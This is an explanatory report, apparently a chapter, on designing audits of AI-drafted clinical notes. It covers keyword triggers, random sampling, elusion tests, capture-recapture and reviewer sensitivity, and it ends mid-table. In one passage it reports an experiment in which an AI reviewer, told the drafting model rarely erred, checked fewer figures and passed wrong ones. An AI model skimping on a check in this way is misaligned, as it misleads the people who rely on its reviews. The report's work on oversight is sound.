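The blood-thinner rule takes up 10 reviewer hours and has found nothing, but one month is too little evidence to retire it. After 100 clean reviews, its precision could still be as high as 3%, and a rule with 2% precision would find nothing in 100 reviews 13% of the time. After three such months, the upper bound would be 1%, and the group could reasonably drop the rule or narrow it to notes that change the dose. Notes that match a retired rule return to the unflagged pool, where the random sample can still select them.

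A rule that never matches takes no reviewer time, but it may be broken. The group can test it with an invented note that should match and contains brand names, abbreviations and common misspellings.

Frequent triggers need particular scrutiny. In the Swedish test, blood transfusion was one of the most common triggers, but fewer than 5% of its matches pointed to an adverse event, partly because five transfusions to one patient counted as five matches. Precision also varied by department, from 10% in emergency medicine to 26% in general medicine. Unbeck and colleagues cut the list from 88 triggers to 29 after another round of expert discussion.

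### The Global Trigger Tool and voluntary reporting

The best-known evidence for triggers in hospitals comes from the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, developed in 2003. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the tool with two other methods on the same 795 randomly selected patient records from three large US hospitals.

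| Method | Adverse events found | Share of the 393 found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed every sampled record in full. Compared with that review, the tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, and voluntary reports identified none. Half of the researchers worked for IHI, but *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review in which voluntary reports also captured few adverse events, about 4% of those that trigger-based review found.

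The Global Trigger Tool has people review a random sample of patient records, usually 20 a month, so these results do not mean that a list of keywords would find 90% of the dangerous notes among the group's 20,000. Two reviewers, typically nurses, independently search each record for triggers for up to 20 minutes. One trigger is a blood test showing very slow clotting, which prompts the reviewer to look for signs of bleeding. The reviewers also count any adverse event they find without a trigger. They then agree on their findings, and a physician makes the final decision.

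The triggers therefore help experts read records that have already been selected at random. *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* says that the triggers' accuracy matters less than the sampling and the structured review. The comparison by Classen and colleagues is good evidence that experts who read a random sample find much more than staff report, but it only weakly supports using triggers to choose which notes the experts read.

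The difference also affects whether results stay comparable when the trigger list changes. Griffin and Resar removed several triggers that had proved unhelpful and assured hospitals that old and new results would remain comparable, because the tool measures adverse events in a random sample. The hospital group can't assume the same, because if it adds a good rule in June, its triggers will find more errors that month even if the software has not changed. It should record the date of every change and avoid reading the monthly count as a trend.

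The tool also counts only actual physical harm, not every severe error in a note, so it leaves out a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught. As far as possible, it also excludes harm from failing to give a patient needed care.

### Keyword and random review in finance

Securities firms have combined keywords with random samples since long before hospitals began using generative AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, once required firms to review all of their representatives' correspondence about securities transactions. Email made this impractical, and the rules changed in 1998 to let firms design their own review procedures.

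FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) discusses two methods of reviewing messages. In lexicon-based review, software flags messages that contain words or phrases from a list. In random review, supervisors read a percentage of all messages, regardless of content. Because each method has weaknesses, the notice advises firms to consider using both. It warns that the keyword systems of the time could not read encrypted attachments or text inside images, and that brokers could avoid detection by choosing other words.

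Much of the advice to firms on lexicons would also suit a hospital. Firms should include their own business jargon, cover the languages they use with customers, and regularly check for words to add or remove. They should also be able to exclude standard disclaimers, since a phrase like "firm does not guarantee" would flag every email containing it. Similarly, if a hospital ends all its discharge letters with a suicide helpline number, a self-harm trigger could flag every letter.

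A firm can leave some matches unread, but it should record why. A hospital with too many matches to read could review a random sample and weight the results.

FINRA sets no minimum or fixed percentage for random review. The amount must be reasonable given the firm's size, business and customers, and a broker with a disciplinary record may warrant a higher percentage. The notice is regulatory guidance and reports no test of how much misconduct either method finds, so a hospital cannot use it to decide how to divide its review hours. The case for random review is also somewhat different in a hospital, because some brokers avoid suspicious words on purpose, while errors in software-drafted notes can escape a keyword list without anyone trying to hide them.

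FINRA's current advice on sampling is less specific for generative AI than for email. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that FINRA's existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and that member firms most often use it to summarise documents and extract information from them. The report suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which may include keeping logs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. It does not say how many outputs to check, how to select them or whether to use keywords.

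### Fluent errors and omissions

Keywords work best when an error leaves an unusual word or number in the text, but errors in generated notes often do not. For example, if a patient reports that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs, a generated note may list the pain as unrelated to exercise. Every word in that note is ordinary, and a rule that flags "chest pain" would catch it only by also flagging every accurate note about chest pain. A dose of 50 mg instead of 15 mg can be just as hard to spot if doctors commonly prescribe both.

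Rules that check legal citations have the same weakness. A check against a database will catch an invented case, but it will pass a real case that decided the opposite of what the draft claims, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing fact leaves no word to match. If the software leaves out a patient's remark about suicide, searching the note for self-harm terms will find nothing. The same search will flag many accurate notes that say the patient has no suicidal thoughts. This gap is serious because major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied.

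A rule can detect some omissions by comparing the note with another document. One rule in the table flags the note if the transcript contains self-harm terms and the note doesn't. But it would miss the omission if the patient said only that he doesn't see the point any more, because that contains no term on the list. Comparisons also produce false alarms when the software rightly leaves something out, such as an allergy that the patient's mother has. Automated graders that read both documents for meaning may do better.

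Event triggers do not depend on wording, but many severe errors have no immediate consequence. A note that omits a penicillin allergy may do no harm until a doctor prescribes penicillin two years later. A trigger that flags return visits within seven days would miss this error, and extending the window to two years would flag a large share of all patients.

### Testing what the triggers left behind

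In the example, the 19,600 notes that no trigger flagged contain 12 severe errors. After reading the flagged notes, the group has 60 reviewer hours left, enough to read a random sample of 600 of the others. That sample will miss all 12 errors 69% of the time. If the group finds no severe errors in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the severe error rate in the unflagged notes, which is about 98 notes. The triggers caught eight errors and up to 98 might remain, so their recall could be from about 8% to 100%.

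Lawyers use an elusion test to check for relevant documents that a search missed. In a large lawsuit, each side has to search millions of documents for those relevant to the other side's requests, and lawyers increasingly use software to choose which ones people read. An elusion test takes a random sample from the discard pile, which is the set of documents the search left behind. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in the whole pile, called the elusion rate. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the test has become popular partly because random samples of the whole collection are burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

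A low elusion rate does not imply high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that the two have different denominators. In their example, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. A search selects 100,000 documents, and 5% of the 900,000 in the discard pile are relevant. That is 45,000 missed documents, so recall is only 55%. The gap is wider for the hospital group, whose true elusion rate is 12 in 19,600, or 0.06%, with a recall of 40%. A manager could correctly report that 99.94% of unflagged notes were free of severe errors, even though the triggers had missed most of the notes that contained them.

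The elusion test takes many hours of review when errors are rare. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12, the group would have to spend 433 hours reviewing about 4,330 unflagged notes. If the sample of 600 contains one error, that error represents about 33 notes, and the estimated total for the month is 41 instead of the true 20.

Even so, the mixed design is a good use of the group's 100 hours. Reviewers find an average of 8.4 severe errors a month, compared with one in a simple random sample of 1,000 notes. The standard error of the estimated total is the same, at 19.5 notes, because knowing the number of errors among flagged notes makes up for the smaller sample of unflagged ones. The main drawback is a higher upper bound on the total when the random reviews find no severe errors in a month. The bound is then 106 notes, including the eight that the triggers caught, compared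 with 60 after a simple random sample with none.

Event triggers complicate the random draw because the group does not know at the end of the week which notes a later readmission will flag. The group can instead draw from all the notes as they appear and sort the sampled notes into flagged and unflagged later. A draw of 612 notes from all 20,000 would contain about 600 unflagged notes, and reviewers would have read the other 12 or so anyway because they are flagged.

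An elusion test also cannot detect errors that reviewers overlooked in the notes they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example in which lawyers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. An elusion sample gives an estimate of 80,000 relevant documents among the unread ones, which puts recall at 76%. When experts check samples of the lawyers' decisions, they find that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, but that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are too. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

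The author, Douglas Forrest, works for a document-review company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But he also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the same problem appeared in a real review. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, recall was 64%. Courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing litigation have rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone and ordered samples of the accepted, rejected and unread documents.

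Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, likewise recommend drawing one sample from the full collection when a review combines several methods. For the hospital group, this means a second expert should check a random sample of the 392 flagged notes that reviewers judged harmless.

### Estimating errors that no channel found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many errors both the triggers and the complaints have missed. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 40% of the fish in the lake.

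Suppose that over a quarter the hospital group's triggers find 24 severe errors and complaints reveal 10, of which the triggers had also found 4. The triggers therefore found 40% of the errors that complaints revealed. If they found 40% of all the others too, the total is 24/0.4, or 60. In general, if one channel finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂ and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

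N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The two channels together found 24 + 10 − 4 = 30 different errors, so an estimated 30 remain. The estimate is exactly right here because the group's software makes 20 severe errors a month.

The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an error that leads to a complaint is as likely as any other to match a trigger. This is often false. A dose rule and a pharmacist are both likely to catch a tenfold overdose of insulin, but both may miss a subtle distortion in the patient's history. Suppose that, as a result, 8 of the 10 complaints concern errors that the triggers also found.

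| Errors found by both channels | Estimated recall of the triggers | Estimated total | Estimated errors found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 | 4 |

The true total is still 60, but the two channels have now found only 26 different errors. That leaves 34 hidden, while the estimate is 4. A large overlap may only show that both channels find the same obvious errors, not that they have found nearly all of them. The group can make this worse by building its triggers from past complaints, since the triggers will then match the kinds of error that users already report.

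Dependence between methods can also raise the estimate. If a trigger leads an expert to correct a note before the patient sees it, the patient has nothing to complain about, so the overlap between triggers and complaints shrinks. In the study by Classen and colleagues, the counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. A common correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. For the tool's 354 events and the 4 voluntary reports, this gives 355 × 5/1 − 1, or 1,774 adverse events. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the full review at one hospital, which suggested that the tool had missed few affected patients.

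Small counts add further uncertainty. Even if the channels are independent, an overlap of 4 in 10 is compatible at 95% confidence with a total as high as about 150. The hospital should therefore publish the three counts along with any estimate. If it has good reason to think both channels favour obvious errors, it can treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

A random sample is a better second channel than complaints because an error's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how obvious it is. But sampling is slow. At 612 random notes a month, the group would find about seven severe errors in a year. If its triggers had flagged three of the seven, the estimated recall would be 43%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 10% to 82%.

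## Reviewer accuracy and workload

Every upper bound so far assumes that reviewers recognise all the severe errors in the notes they read. In practice they miss some, and a note with a missed error is counted as clean, which makes the software look safer than it is. The hospital group can correct for this if it knows its reviewer sensitivity, the share of severe errors in reviewed notes that reviewers recognise. Estimating sensitivity takes some of the group's 100 reviewer hours.

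### How missed errors weaken a bound

Suppose a share p of all notes contain a severe error and reviewers recognise a share s of those errors. A random review then turns up a severe error with probability s × p. After n clean reviews, the rule of three limits s × p to about 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(n × s)

If reviewers recognise 70% of severe errors, 1,000 reviews that find none put an upper bound of about 0.43% on the true rate, compared with 0.3% if reviewers caught every severe error. This raises the upper bound from 60 affected notes a month to 86. The hospital would need about 1,430 clean reviews to lower the bound to 0.3%.

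Reviewers can also call a harmless note dangerous. Specificity, written c, is the share of notes without a severe error that reviewers correctly pass. The share of notes that reviewers report as severe is

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. It works poorly when errors are rare, because a small mistake in the specificity, c, can then greatly distort the estimate. With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, 1,000 reviews produce about 11 reports of severe errors, of which fewer than one is real. If the hospital believed its specificity was 99.2%, it would estimate the true rate at 0.39%, almost four times too high.

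A second expert can check all 11 reports in about an hour, which is a better use of time than refining the estimate of c. After the expert removes the false alarms, the hospital only has to divide the remaining count by s. But checking the reports can only lower the count, because it doesn't find errors that the first reviewer missed.

An average sensitivity can also mislead. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of false statements but only 50% of omissions. If severe errors are split evenly between the two, the average sensitivity is 70%, but a sample in which reviewers find no severe errors doesn't show whether that split is right. If all the severe errors were omissions, the sensitivity would be 50% and the bound would be 0.6%. A cautious hospital therefore uses its reviewers' lowest sensitivity for any type of error it cares about. No number of reviews gives a bound on errors that reviewers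 cannot recognise at all, such as a misheard dose that appears in both the note and the transcript.

### Fluent drafts and rare errors

There is little direct evidence on how many errors people catch in generated notes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, found no study that measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in AI-drafted notes they sign. They also argue that people are prone to accept a fluent draft quickly, because reading a finished note takes less effort than working out what it should say.

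*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on reliance in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

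These figures overstate the danger for a review programme in one respect, because the radiologists used the suggestions as advice, while a reviewer's job is to look for mistakes. The suggestions were also simulated, and each was a single category rather than paragraphs of prose. According to the review, none of its studies directly tested whether fluent text makes people more trusting.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when they believe the software rarely makes mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted financial briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, but a doctor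 who has read 300 error-free notes in a row may also come to believe that the software rarely makes mistakes.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

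Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they gave 100 old cases, 50 of them with cancer, fictitious names and added them to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%).

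Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one session. They missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, which means that many of the missed tumours were visible. The session also differed from clinical work in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there.

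If the hospital's reviewers behaved like the radiologists in the clinic, their sensitivity would be 70%. The hospital would have estimated 88% from a test session in which half the notes had errors, and would have reported a bound of 0.34% instead of 0.43% after 1,000 clean reviews. All these experiments used images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for written notes. But severe errors in the hospital's random sample are ten times rarer than the cancers in that clinic.

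The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also increased false alarms. A hospital could try this with a short practice set at the start of each review session, and a second expert would catch the extra false alarms.

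### How far experts agree

Without an answer key, a hospital can at least compare the verdicts of two reviewers. The simplest measure is the percentage of notes on which they agree, but it is largely uninformative when severe errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 notes and each reports one severe error, but in different notes. They agree on 99.8% of the notes even though neither reported the error that the other did.

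Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each reviewer gave the same number of each verdict as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the two reviewers with one error each, kappa is about zero. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers the same risk score, but kappa was only 0.491, with an interval from just below 0 to 1. Too few answers had an unusual score to determine whether the raters agreed about danger.

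Studies of generated clinical text report everything from weak to good agreement.

| Source | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* | Quality of rehabilitation reports | Kappa 0.354 |
| *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) | Clinical risk of errors | Overlap index 0.347 |
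| *CARE* (2026) | Which sentences are hallucinated | F1 0.44 to 0.80 |
| *CARE* | Which facts the summary omits | F1 0.72 to 0.85 |
| *VeriFact* (2025) | Whether the record supports a single claim | 88.5% of claims |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Chatbot conversations, with a structured rubric | About 0.77, corrected for chance |

F1 is the share of flags that two reviewers have in common. If each flags 25 sentences and 11 are the same, F1 is 22/50, or 0.44. The rows cannot be ranked because they use different measures, but experts seem to agree more when they answer a narrow question or follow a written rubric.

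*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* describes a case in which three physicians disagreed about the errors in a model's timeline of a patient's history. One reported that the timeline left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which mattered for the diagnosis. The other two objected to the dates of the patient's visits and did not mention the bypass. A review programme that used only one of those two would have recorded a dating error but not the missing bypass.

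A written severity scale helps reviewers grade errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians grade 32 findings already graded under a written rubric. The clinicians' grades matched the existing ones in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away. The two clinicians graded different findings, so the result shows that each could follow the rubric but doesn't measure whether they agreed with each other. It also covers only errors that somebody had already found.

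High agreement does not prove high sensitivity either. Two reviewers who both skim a fluent note will agree that it is fine.

### Scored peer review in radiology

Radiologists have long reread random samples of one another's work. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology (ACR) programme, a radiologist rereads a colleague's case and scores their agreement with the original reading. Low scores mean agreement or a minor discrepancy, and high scores mean a serious one.

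Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports on 10 abdominal radiologists who compared a year of random review, modelled on RADPEER, with a year in which colleagues submitted cases that contained errors. The random reviews covered nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 minor discrepancies but no significant or major ones. The 190 submitted cases contained 94 significant and 36 major errors.

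Colleagues submitted those cases because they contained errors, so the comparison is not a fair test of yield. It does raise doubts about the count of zero, though. If the 1,700 reviews were right to find no significant or major errors, the rate of such errors is below about 0.18%. At that rate, a department would have to read about 74,000 cases to produce the 130 that colleagues submitted, and more if they did not submit every one. Ten radiologists might just manage that in a year, but it seems more likely that the reviewers missed some serious errors or scored them leniently.

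Blinded studies support that suspicion. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), eight neuroradiologists read 119 randomly selected scans twice without seeing the earlier reading, and the two readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* mentions disagreement rates of 30% or more in some blinded research. It suggests that reluctance to criticise colleagues explains part of the gap, but adds that research studies contain more abnormal scans and ask readers to record more findings. Contradictory readings also don't always involve a serious error.

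The scores were unreliable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists scored the same 25 cases with RADPEER. Kappa was 0.11, and only 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories. In 20 of the cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was any discrepancy.

The way cases reach reviewers also affects how often they report problems. To stop reviewers from favouring certain cases, a Loyola University team had software choose cases at random inside the imaging system. Radiologists then reported significant discrepancies five times as often, according to Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies*.

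Many departments have responded by moving to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them without scores. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues describe this change at their four institutions in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2018). They found that random audits rarely turned up serious errors and that meetings about scores became arguments over the number assigned. They advise departments to keep learning separate from judging individual performance, but disagreed among themselves about whether random audits were still worth the time.

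ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* reports that radiologists added corrections or comments to 11.2% of reports reviewed with a peer-learning tool, compared with 0.27% of those reviewed with scores. The tool was designed to pass on follow-up and feedback, so the 41-fold gap does not mean that it detected errors 41 times as well. *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR), explains that the College accepted peer learning as a second route to accreditation in 2021. ACR's *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* describes RADPEER QI, a newer ACR product that combines scored review with peer learning.

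Peer learning cannot replace the hospital group's random sample, because submitted cases alone are not enough to calculate an error rate. But the group can copy peer learning's practice of keeping case review separate from performance ratings. Reviewers have less reason to be lenient when they judge the software's draft than when they judge a colleague's work, as long as managers don't use the results to rate the doctors who signed the notes.

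### Source material, blinding and second readers

The most basic remedy is to give reviewers the transcript or recording, because the note alone doesn't show what was omitted. Doctors' own notes are a poor substitute. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Having the transcript may not be enough to catch omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs that could read both the transcript and the note. When a judge scored a flawed note and a correct version separately, it gave the flawed one the lower score 79% to 94% of the time if the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% if it was an omission. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of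 two such methods still caught only 37% of notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6% of correct notes.

Human reviewers could work in the same order by listing the allergies, drugs, doses and warning signs in the transcript before opening the note. This would also keep the draft note from influencing how they read the transcript. That study did not test this method on people, and the extra step makes each review longer.

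Legal work has the same difficulty with omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation but can discover a missing authority only by redoing the research. It also argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because a judgment about one document does not generalise to others. That is right about a single court filing, because a sample of other filings cannot show that it is sound. But a firm with a complete list of its filings can draw a random sample and estimate how many contain errors, provided that its reviewers redo the research.

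Blinding takes less work. The hospital can put random and flagged notes in the same queue and hide from reviewers why each note is there, how an automated grader rated it and what another reviewer decided. If reviewers know which notes are random, they may read them less carefully because they don't expect to find errors. Mixing also makes severe errors less rare in the queue. About 1% of notes contain one in a queue of 400 flagged and 400 random notes, compared with 0.1% in a queue of random notes alone.

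Double reading means that two experts read the same note. If each recognises 70% of severe errors and they miss errors independently, together they recognise 91% (1 − 0.3²). But readers tend to miss the same things. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies. In one, single readers found 64% of lung nodules on low-dose scans, two readers found 79% and three found 87%. If their misses had been independent, two readers would have found 87% and three would have found 95%.

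A second reader also adds false alarms. In a study of bowel X-rays in the same review, double reading raised sensitivity from 68% to 82% but lowered specificity from 96% to 91%. Two readers also seem to detect more when they read separately. For chest X-rays, two independent readers found 46% of lung cancers, compared with 37% when they read together and 33% for a single reader. Geijer and Geijer conclude that systematic double reading takes so many hours that it may be worthwhile only for selected high-risk examinations.

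Double reading is also an inefficient way to lower the upper bound on the error rate. Reading each note twice halves the number of notes the hospital can cover and at most doubles the share of errors found in each, so reading new notes is always at least as good. With 70% sensitivity, 1,000 single readings that find no errors give an upper bound of 0.43%. Double readings of 500 notes that find no errors give 0.66%, even if the two readers miss errors independently. The best reasons to read a note twice are to confirm a reported error, to catch a missed error in a dangerous category, and to measure how much reviewers disagree.

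In an older experiment on 100 chest X-rays, described in Geijer and Geijer's review, the most effective way to resolve disagreements between two reviewers was to have a third person read the case without knowing what the other two disagreed about. This reduced errors by 37%. At the hospital, this method would add a third review only for disputed notes.

Tired reviewers need shorter sessions. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes 10,090 scans read by 32 radiology fellows. The error rate rose from 1.1% in the first half of the day shift to 2.6% in the second, and from 2.5% to 3.7% at night. Harder cases later in the shift could explain some of the increase, but spreading reviews over more days is little burden on the hospital.

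### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

A hospital can learn almost nothing about reviewers' sensitivity to severe errors from second readings of random notes, because at its error rate 100 random notes contain 0.1 severe errors on average. It can instead add notes with a known severe error to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues suggest routine audits of this kind, using inserted mammograms like those in their study.

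The table covers the case where reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors. It shows the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result at one-sided 95% confidence, and the resulting bound after 1,000 clean reviews.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Bound on the severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 60% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 40 | 68% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% | 0.41% |
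| 200 | 160 | 75% | 0.40% |

If the hospital knew that sensitivity was exactly 80%, the bound would be 0.37%. Between 50 and 100 seeded errors are therefore enough for most purposes, and another 100 barely improve the bound. Estimating sensitivity separately for omissions and false statements requires 50 to 100 seeded errors of each type. Because both the sensitivity limit and the sample result can be wrong, the final bound has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. Using 97.5% limits for both raises this to 95%.

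Realistic errors are hard to write. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged 50 contradictions that a language model had planted in research papers and found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Reviewers may notice such errors more easily than real ones. Omissions are hard to create in clinical notes because the notes repeat information. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

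The best seeds are probably real errors from earlier reviews, with new names and dates, but these include only errors that somebody found. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A seed collection built from the errors those systems caught would have left out these seven, which were the hardest cases.

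Seeding also makes errors more common. Twenty seeds a month in the mixed queue of 800 notes would raise the share with a severe error from 1% to about 3.4%, and reviewers might become more alert. The measured sensitivity could then slightly overstate their sensitivity to real errors. The seeds alone probably won't improve detection much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positive cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

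Seeded notes must never reach a patient's record. The inserted mammograms had fictitious identities, and when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the system revealed that it had been inserted. The hospital should likewise tell reviewers that the queue contains seeded notes, without identifying them, and exclude those notes from the results before calculating an error rate.

### How long a review takes

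The hospital's 6 minutes per review is an assumption, and published times vary with the task. The Canadian cancer registry allowed one minute to classify a pathology report, while reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool have up to 20 minutes per patient record. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues read 100 mammograms in about three hours, or about 1.8 minutes each. None of these tasks involves comparing a generated note with a conversation.

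Lijo studied other professional work by reanalysing GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from many occupations. Checking a GPT-5 output took about 28% of the time an expert needed to do the task unaided, so review time alone limits the possible speedup to 3.6 times. At that ratio, a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write would take 25 minutes to check. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

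Review time probably depends most on the length of the source material. Ten minutes of conversation at 150 words a minute produces a 1,500-word transcript, which takes 6 minutes to read once at 250 words a minute. Six minutes therefore suits a short consultation, or a reviewer who searches the transcript for particular facts. An hour-long consultation would need much longer. The hospital should time its first 50 reviews and recalculate its plan.

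Time and sensitivity depend on each other. In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (here a number of minutes, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With Lijo's illustrative value of 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 45% of errors in 3 minutes, 70% in 6 and 91% in 12. Since the first minutes find the most, many quick reviews would give a lower bound than a few slow ones. But every review also has a fixed cost, such as opening the record. If that takes 2 of the minutes, the best total is about 6 minutes, and 4 or 8 would be nearly as good. The model has not been tested on clinicians, and omissions may not yield to a quick look at all.

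The earlier estimates of about 300 hours to rule out a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 hours for 0.01% assume perfect reviewers. The next table gives the hours needed for a 0.1% bound when reviewers find no severe errors.

| Minutes per review | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 374 | 428 |
| 12 | 599 | 749 | 856 |
| 20 | 998 | 1,248 | 1,426 |

For a bound of 0.01%, every figure is ten times as high. Slow reviews with 70% sensitivity would then take more than 14,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for eight experts.

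### A monthly plan for 100 reviewer hours

The hospital group can now divide its hours among the methods it needs.

| Work | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notes flagged by triggers | 400 | 40 |
| Notes drawn at random from the full list | 400 | 40 |
| Second readings | 100 | 10 |
| Investigating complaints | As reports arrive | 10 |

The 400 flagged notes contain 8 of the month's 20 severe errors. At 80% sensitivity, reviewers would recognise about 6.4 of those 8, and the random notes would add about one more every five months. In ten hours, the group can compare about 100 reported notes with their transcripts, so in a busy month it has to start with the most serious complaints.

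A second expert should check every severe error that reviewers report. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless notes severe, they will report about 15 severe errors a month, roughly half of them real. Another 20 second readings a month can go to seeded notes, which gives 60 seeded notes a quarter. The remaining 65 or so can be blind second readings of randomly chosen notes, to measure agreement on milder errors.

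Only the random part of the sample supports an upper bound on the severe error rate across all 20,000 notes. If its 400 reviews find no severe errors, the bound is 0.75%, or 150 notes a month. If 1,200 random reviews over a quarter find none, the bound is 0.25%, or about 0.31% if reviewers catch 80% of severe errors.

However, with a true rate of 0.1% and 80% sensitivity, reviewers would find at least one severe error in the random notes in 62% of quarters. If they find exactly one, the bound is 0.40%, or 0.49% after correcting for sensitivity.

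Two other ways of dividing the same 100 hours involve different tradeoffs, though both keep 10 hours for complaints. In the first, reviewers read only the notes flagged by the three most precise triggers in the earlier example, which matched 150 notes containing six severe errors. The second drops triggers and second readings.

| | Balanced plan | Three best triggers | Random notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
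| Flagged notes | 400 | 150 | 0 |
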